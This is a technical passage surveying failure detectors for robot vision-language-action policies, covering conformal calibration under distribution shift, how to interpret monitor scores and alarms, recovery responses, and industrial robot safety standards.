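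In simulation, they collected the data on LIBERO-Spatial and tested the probe on LIBERO-Plus. On a real Franka arm, the test included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
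|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, altered rollouts in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot with π0, SAFE and every version of SAFECAST have a lower F1 than a program that always predicts failure. That program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate, which its F1 implies was about 58%. It would be useless in practice because it flags every success as a failure, so a detector with a lower F1 isn't necessarily worthless.

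The low F1 scores show that the detectors missed many failures. With a false-alarm target of 10%, F1 was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. If their alarms were at least as precise as random ones, SAFE caught about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth. Even with a target of 90%, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.665.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC" of 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST on the same test. They compute the area using only the TPRs and FPRs at the thresholds that their false-alarm targets produce, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary AUROCs, which cover every possible threshold. If the FPR ran from 0.1 to 0.7, a perfect detector would get 0.60 and random alarms would get 0.24. Always predicting failure produces a single point and gets 0, although its ordinary AUROC would be 0.5. A value of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that SAFECAST ranks rollouts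 worse than chance.

Adding altered rollouts only to the calibration data raised the measure from 0.26 to 0.34 for π0 on the real robot. This changed the thresholds but not the probe or its scores, so the ranking stayed the same and an ordinary AUROC would have too.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also added different lighting, table textures, passive instructions and negative phrasing to the probe's training. This generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and simple rewordings, except in ROC-AUC for π0. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so the probe got less training on each kind of change.

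SAFECAST mainly widens the calibration range to include changes that the engineer thought of. LIBERO-Plus also contains other changes, such as new camera positions, so some of the gain in simulation may come from better detection beyond the changes the engineer included, but the averages don't show how much. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse outside the added conditions and that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

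### Keeping the old threshold

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests whether a threshold still works after the conditions change. Its detector, PFD, creates four variants of the policy by adding small random changes to some of the network's weight matrices W:

W′ = W + (s/√d) A Bᵀ

The matrices A and B contain random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and s controls the size of the change. The original policy and its variants receive the same observation and starting noise. The failure score is the variance between their proposed actions, averaged over the last five predictions. In familiar situations, the training data should determine the action firmly enough that small changes in the weights have little effect. Higher variance suggests that the training data do not firmly determine the action.

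Comparing policy variants with slightly different weights might reveal errors that sampling several actions from one policy can miss. If a policy heads for the wrong mug every time, its samples agree, but the variants might not.

The researchers set a threshold for each of four LIBERO task sets, using 50 successful rollouts and a 5% false-alarm target. They then applied the same thresholds to 6,000 rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, with changes to the objects' positions, surroundings or appearance.

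| Score | Average AUROC | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.866 | 76.0% |
| Variance between sampled actions | 0.814 | 71.2% |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 70.6% |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 63.0% |
| Distance to clusters of familiar activations | 0.625 | 56.8% |

PFD did best on average, but its balanced accuracy ranged from 61% to 91% across the twelve altered task sets. When the surroundings changed in the Spatial tasks, the distance to familiar activations still separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.948. At the old threshold, however, its balanced accuracy was only 68%, and it either missed more than 60% of the failures or flagged more than 60% of the successes. The paper doesn't list false-positive rates separately, so readers can't tell how far any detector's rate was from the 5% target.

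In a real-robot experiment, the researchers set the threshold with a green cup and then tested with a black one. PFD had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on 30 successes and 20 failures. Random network distillation reached 90.8%, possibly because unfamiliarity was a good sign of failure in this single, controlled task.

PFD needs no extra training, but the engineer has to choose the size of the weight changes, and the researchers used failed rollouts to choose it. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where a value of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than chance.

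PFD comes closer to extending the calibration range than the repairs that need new outcomes, because its threshold remained useful under several changes it hadn't been tested on beforehand. But an engineer can't know in advance whether the next change will resemble the best of those cases or the worst. Strict thresholds can also leave a margin for error, as VLA-TuG's did when its false-alarm rate rose on unseen tasks.

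### A temperature that depends on the anomaly

Mao and colleagues adjusted confidence without setting a new threshold, in a study of a small self-driving car called a DonkeyCar. A neural network predicts from a camera image whether the car will still be safe a short time later. Ordinary temperature scaling would soften all its predictions equally. Mao and colleagues made the temperature depend on how unusual the situation is:

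p = σ(ℓ / T(ρ, δ))

Here ℓ is the network's logit for "safe". The image score ρ measures how poorly a second network reconstructs the recent camera images. The dynamics score δ combines uncertainty about the car's future movement with patterns in its steering. The system also averages the prediction over the original image and eight versions with altered contrast, colour or noise.

Mao and colleagues fitted the temperature on normal driving and artificially altered data, then tested it under four real faults absent from those data: darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing. The average ECE was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best competing method. This is evidence that the calibration extended beyond the conditions used for fitting, though in a driving robot rather than a manipulator.

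The extension relies on the stated assumption that two situations with the same raw confidence and anomaly scores are about equally safe, whatever caused the anomaly. For a robot arm reaching for a mug, a patterned tablecloth and a fogged lens might produce the same reconstruction error, but only the fog would make the arm miss. Using the same temperature for both would make the confidence too low for the tablecloth or too high for the fog. A variable temperature, like a fixed one, also can't reverse a prediction that favours the wrong outcome.

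Mao and colleagues had expected image reconstruction to miss faults in steering and timing. In the test, these faults soon pushed the car off its usual path, which also made the camera images unusual. The image score therefore accounted for the calibration gains, and the dynamics score added little. This may not hold for a robot arm watched by a fixed camera, because the fault may change much less of the image than when a car drifts and its whole view changes. A joint that moves 5% too slowly, for example, may shift only a small part of the arm by a few millimetres.

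### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

Weighted conformal prediction corrects the threshold when the mix of conditions changes but each condition still produces the same distribution of scores. This is called covariate shift. For each condition x, let p(x) be its frequency among the successful calibration rollouts and q(x) its frequency among successful rollouts now. Each calibration rollout receives the weight

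w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If M_i is the highest score in calibration rollout i, the threshold is the smallest δ that satisfies

Σ_{i: M_i ≤ δ} w(x_i) / (Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rank rule.

Suppose an engineer has 80 successful rollouts in daylight and 20 under a lamp, but 80% of the robot's successes now happen under the lamp. To correct for this, each daylight rollout gets a weight of 0.25 and each lamp rollout a weight of 4, so the lamp rollouts contribute 80% of the total weight. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σ w)²/Σ w², gives about 31, so the 100 weighted rollouts are only about as informative as 31 equally weighted ones.

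A larger change can leave too few relevant rollouts to set a threshold. If only five of the 100 calibration rollouts took place under the lamp and the robot now works only there, each of the five gets a weight of 20. The new rollout also gets a weight of 20, which is 17% of the total of 120, so no finite threshold can meet a 5% target. If no calibration rollout took place under the lamp, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined, so weighting cannot extend the calibration range.

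Engineers seldom know the density ratio q(x)/p(x). They can estimate it for the lamp by counting rollouts with it on or off, but counting is impractical for camera images, which contain many thousands of values. One solution is to train a classifier to distinguish old observations from new ones and estimate the ratio from its odds. If the classifier separates them easily, as the shift detector in VLA-Scope did, most old rollouts get a weight close to zero and contribute little to the calibration. The method also fails if a policy update or a worn joint changes the scores under the same visible conditions.

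### Updating the threshold from outcomes

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't need a density ratio. It changes the threshold as outcomes arrive. Let e_t be 1 if the t-th successful rollout triggered a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. The working target α_t, which sets the next threshold, follows the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

With a long-run target α of 5% and a step size γ of 0.02, each false alarm lowers α_t by 1.9 percentage points and so raises the threshold. Each success without an alarm raises α_t by 0.1 points. The changes balance when one success in 20 triggers an alarm.

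Adding up the updates over T successful rollouts gives

average of e_t = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The monitor raises no alarm when α_t is 0 or below and always raises one when α_t is 1 or above. This keeps α_t close to the range from 0 to 1, so the last term shrinks as T grows. In the example, with α_t starting at 5%, the average false-alarm rate is at most 11.9% after 50 successful rollouts and 5.3% after 1,000. The bound holds however the conditions change, but it limits only the average over time, so many false alarms can still occur just after a change.

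The method requires the outcomes of flagged runs, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. Ignoring the stopped runs makes the problem worse, because every recorded success is then a run without an alarm. The working target keeps rising and the threshold keeps falling until the monitor stops every run. To get the missing outcomes, an operator would have to let some flagged runs continue and accept that some will cause damage.

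Failed runs that the robot logs as successes also distort the updates. If the monitor correctly flags one, the update treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold. If outcomes are logged reliably, adaptive conformal prediction can keep moving the edge of the calibration range as conditions change. But it can adjust only after rollouts under the new conditions, so it can't protect the first ones.

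## How to read a score, an alarm and a silence

While a robot works, its monitor gives the operator a score and either raises an alarm or stays silent. To interpret these outputs for the current run, the operator also needs to know how often the policy fails and which rollouts the engineer used to calibrate the monitor.

### What a score of 0.9 can mean

A score of 0.9 may be a distance, a rank or a probability. The detector in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) outputs the distance between the features of the current wrist-camera image and those of the most similar image from normal runs. The best threshold was 29.7 for a robot reaching for a door handle and 50.0 for another robot placing an object in a bowl. A score of 40 would therefore trigger an alarm in the door task but not in the bowl task, and 0.9 would be far below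 both thresholds.

If a score of 0.9 is a percentile rank among successful calibration rollouts, 10% of those rollouts scored at least that high. Suppose one run in ten fails, and 90% of the failed runs reach 0.9. In every 100 runs, 9 failures and 9 successes reach that score, so a run that reaches it has a 50% chance of failing.

Even a score designed as a probability doesn't always mean a 90% chance of failure. The operator needs to know:

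- What event it refers to. A 90% chance of failing before the time limit may leave more time to act than a 90% chance of dropping the mug within two seconds.
- How many calibration rollouts had a score near 0.9, and how many of them failed. If nine out of ten failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.
- How often the policy failed during calibration. If it now fails less often, a stated 90% is probably too high.
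- Whether the current run resembles the calibration rollouts. If it doesn't, nobody has tested what 0.9 means for it.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure after an alarm. If π is the share of runs that fail, the odds of failure are π/(1 − π) before the monitor's output is known, and

odds after an alarm = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

odds after silence = π/(1 − π) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)

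For a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 18, and silence divides them by 9.5.

| Share of runs that fail | Chance of failure after an alarm | Chance of failure after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

The detector is the same in every row. If developers improve a policy so that it fails in 1% of runs instead of 10%, most alarms become false, even though the detector hasn't become any worse. For the same reason, the guaranteed share of correct alarms in VLA-TuG falls as the failure rate falls.

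Single images show the same effect. Santhanam and colleagues tested their door-handle detector on 467 images, 96 of them anomalous. It flagged 82.3% of the anomalous images, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply 79 correct alarms and 28 false ones, so the detector flagged 7.5% of the normal images. At those rates, if only 2% of the images had been anomalous, about 18% of the alarms would have been correct.

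The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows the two rates. In Ahmed and colleagues' stove task, the best monitor's true FPR could be anywhere from 1% to 53%. If one run in ten fails, an alarm from this monitor would be correct 89% of the time at the lowest FPR and 13% of the time at the highest.

If a change in conditions moves both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to 26%, neither an alarm nor silence changes the odds that a run is failing. The operator would still see a mix of alarms and quiet runs, and so couldn't tell from the screen that the monitor had stopped working.

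### What silence is worth

The 1.2% in the table applies to a run that has ended without an alarm. Silence is weaker evidence of success while the robot is still working. Suppose that by the halfway point, with all runs still in progress, the detector has flagged 30% of the runs that will fail and 2% of those that will succeed. If the overall failure rate is 10%, a run with no alarm so far has a 7.4% chance of failing.

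Silence can also mean that the monitor has no score, for example because a camera has disconnected. The interface should then display "no score" instead of "OK".

### A procedure for reading the monitor

The engineer first records the calibration range: the policy version, tasks, instructions, objects, lighting, camera positions and gripper, and the number of successes and failures under each condition. This record includes only what someone thought to write down, so if the camera bracket later sags by two degrees, the setup will still appear to match it.

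Before each run, software compares the present conditions with the record. It can compare the policy version or the camera's serial number exactly, but deciding whether a new image resembles the calibration images is harder. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions. The range check therefore usually needs a learned detector of unfamiliar input, with its own threshold and its own calibration range. This detector can miss an unfamiliar blue mug if its encoder ignores colour, or reject a scene because of a harmless new tablecloth.

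Giving the range check evidence that the failure detector doesn't use, such as force readings or features from a separately trained encoder, makes a single change less likely to cause errors in both. This helps more than adding another learned detector to verify the range check, which would repeat the problem.

When a run lies outside the monitor's calibration range, the monitor should report "outside range" instead of a high or low risk. The operator then knows that the usual error rates may not apply, but not whether the run will succeed. The report becomes a nuisance if it appears too often. In the VLA-Scope tests, for example, stopping every flagged run would have interrupted most of the runs that went on to succeed.

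Someone should also inspect a random sample of silent runs. The inspector has to look at the mug itself, because the robot's log may contain false successes. If n inspected runs include no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among silent runs is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 100 inspected runs and no failures, the limit is 3%. Lowering it to 1.2% takes about 250 inspected runs without a failure. Confirming that failures are rare therefore takes many spot checks, and a spot check finds a missed failure only after it has happened.

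After any change of policy, camera, gripper or task, the engineer recalibrates with new rollouts and estimates the new failure rate. With gradual wear, it is harder to know when to recalibrate. An alternative is a monitor that keeps learning during deployment. In the simulated tests of *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), such a monitor flagged 8.2 to 8.9% of successful runs across the task sets, compared with 8.2 to 23.2% for SAFE with a fixed threshold band. In the first 20 runs after a change, its false-alarm rate was 10 to 12%, about the same as that of a monitor that had stopped learning, but it caught more failures. Under compound drift, when failures became frequent, its false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Continued learning therefore reduces the need for scheduled recalibration but doesn't replace the other checks.

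### Choosing a response

An alarm that is correct 67% of the time may justify a short pause but not an emergency shutdown. The right response depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause and what a missed failure would damage.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A few seconds | The mug is already slipping |
| Move the arm slightly and continue | A few seconds and a small risk of collision | The policy is heading for the wrong mug |
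| Reset and try again | The whole attempt | The policy repeats its mistake |
| Switch to a stronger policy | Extra computing time | A joint is worn or the camera is blocked |
| Ask a person | The person's time and attention | The mug falls before the person reacts |
| Stop the task | The attempt and the restart | Stopping is itself dangerous |

*AEGIS* (2026) describes a weakness in many recovery methods, which retry with the same failing policy by sampling new actions from it or giving it a new prompt. A more capable policy may succeed, but running one all the time takes a lot of compute, so the paper favours using one selectively.

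Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when it pays to reset the robot after an alarm. They compare the time saved by ending failed runs early with the time lost by interrupting good ones. The highest false-alarm rate at which resetting still pays is

FPR = π/(1 − π) × TPR × (saving per detected failure) / (loss per false alarm)

Suppose a successful mug run takes 30 seconds, a failed one lasts until the 60-second limit, a reset takes 120 seconds and alarms come after 20 seconds on average. Catching a failure saves 40 seconds. With a failure rate of 10%, completing the task from a fresh start takes 50 seconds on average, including the resets after failures. A false alarm adds 160 seconds, which is 120 for the reset plus 50 to complete the task from a fresh start, minus the 10 that the good run still needed.

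With a TPR of 0.90, the break-even FPR is 2.5%. The detector with an FPR of 5% would waste time overall because only two thirds of its alarms are correct, and resets save time overall only if more than 160/(160 + 40) = 80% are. If each failed run ends in a spill that takes five minutes to clean up, and resetting after an alarm always prevents it, the break-even FPR rises to about 18%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.0 to 3.3% before intervening took more time than it saved. They also tested a simple monitor that counts how long the gripper has barely moved, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate. Acting on its alarms took more time per completed task than never intervening, by 0.0835 of the time needed for a reset. Their analysis counts only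 running time and resets, so it applies to harmless failures. Where failures break things, a monitor with more false alarms can still be worthwhile.

They also tested whether a failing run could still be rescued. They restored moments from failed runs in the simulator and let the robot continue many times from each. OpenVLA-OFT had 66 failures on LIBERO-Plus. In 14 of them, simply continuing from at least one moment had an estimated success rate of 50% or more. The number rose to 33 when, before the policy resumed, the robot carried out a fixed manoeuvre in which it froze, lowered and released anything it might be holding, then moved back. In other conditions, the manoeuvre made success less likely. An early alarm is therefore useful only if the robot has a response that works from its current state.

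### Pause, perturb, reset

Santhanam and colleagues tested three successive responses on real robots, starting with the least disruptive. When their detector flags an image, the robot pauses for four to five seconds. If the anomaly persists, the robot moves its arm by a random amount, typically about two centimetres, which may also give the camera a clearer view. If that doesn't help, it returns to a starting position similar to ones from which the policy has succeeded before, and tries again. The time spent on recovery counts towards the run's limit.

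A Kinova Gen3 arm running a policy trained in simulation had to reach a door handle. An xArm 6 running Octo, a general-purpose policy, had to put an apple-like object in a bowl. The researchers deliberately disturbed the runs, for example by blocking the view with a hand or turning the bowl upside down.

| Test | Kinova, door handle | xArm, bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed, without detection and recovery | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
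| Disturbed, with detection and recovery | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Undisturbed | 16 of 25 (64%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The improvement on the Kinova is too large to be chance. On the xArm, the difference is three runs out of 25, which chance could easily produce. Octo also handled some disturbances without recovery, so recovery could improve the results less.

Most of the successful recoveries came from the reset. The next table shows how often a run succeeded after each response.

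| Response | Kinova: successes / attempts | xArm: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 / 48 | 3 / 37 |
| Small movement | 3 / 45 | 2 / 31 |
| Reset | 9 / 42 | 7 / 29 |

These numbers don't prove that resetting works best. The researchers removed the xArm's disturbances after five to eight seconds, so the obstacle may already have gone by the time the robot had paused and moved. Resetting first might have been less successful. The study also didn't test a robot that resets on a timer, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the detector from that of a second attempt.

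Motion blur caused the detector to raise false alarms, which explains some of the many recovery attempts. On the Kinova, most of the remaining failures were collisions with the handle that the detector had missed. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound sensors to detect such collisions.

### Learned monitors beside certified safety functions

A monitor that misses one in ten dropped mugs may still be useful, but missing one in ten collisions with a person is unacceptable for a safeguard. Protecting people is the job of safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards document defines as functions that achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Examples include an emergency stop and a speed limit that the robot cannot exceed. These functions don't assess the task, so none of them needs to act if the arm delivers the wrong mug at a permitted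 speed.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, sets safety requirements for industrial robots. They cover emergency, protective and normal stops, speed-limit monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. They also cover how well safety functions must perform and how faults in them are detected. For robots that share a workspace with people, the standard includes speed and separation monitoring. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes this as using sensors to slow the robot or keep it at a safe distance when someone approaches. Another option is to limit the robot's power and force so that a bump doesn't cause serious harm.

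The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and employ only adults as operators, so it doesn't cover a robot in a home kitchen. Its table of contents lists no clause on learned policies or on monitors that predict task failure. A companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers integrating the robot into a workplace. The US trade association A3 (2025) published the national version of both standards as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, and a third part for users followed in October 2025.

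The Bureau of Indian Standards document notes that established functional-safety standards don't address AI and that some forbid its use. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance instead of requirements, and it classifies AI by its role. If the arm relies on a learned monitor to stop before it hits someone, the monitor is part of the safety function. For the least verifiable kinds of AI, according to the document, no known methods adequately reduce the risk of that use. If the monitor only pauses the arm early and a certified stop still works when the monitor fails, it would probably count as additional risk reduction outside the safety function. This second role is safer for the detectors in this field because their error rates change outside the calibration range.

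The document also recommends a back-up that doesn't use AI, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power. This works only if a fault in the learned software can't disable the back-up. NVIDIA, for example, states that its IGX Thor robot computer has a safety processor with its own power supply and clock, physically isolated from the main AI processors. This isolation protects the safety processor from some faults but doesn't make a learned detector more accurate.

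More specific rules are in preparation. ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to the project page for its German version, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Engineers are to use it with existing functional-safety standards. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

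Another committee draft, ISO's *Robotics* standard 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged ones. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Even stopping these robots can be dangerous, because a humanoid weighing nearly 200 pounds could collapse onto the person the stop was meant to protect, whereas an arm bolted to a table can usually lose power without falling over.
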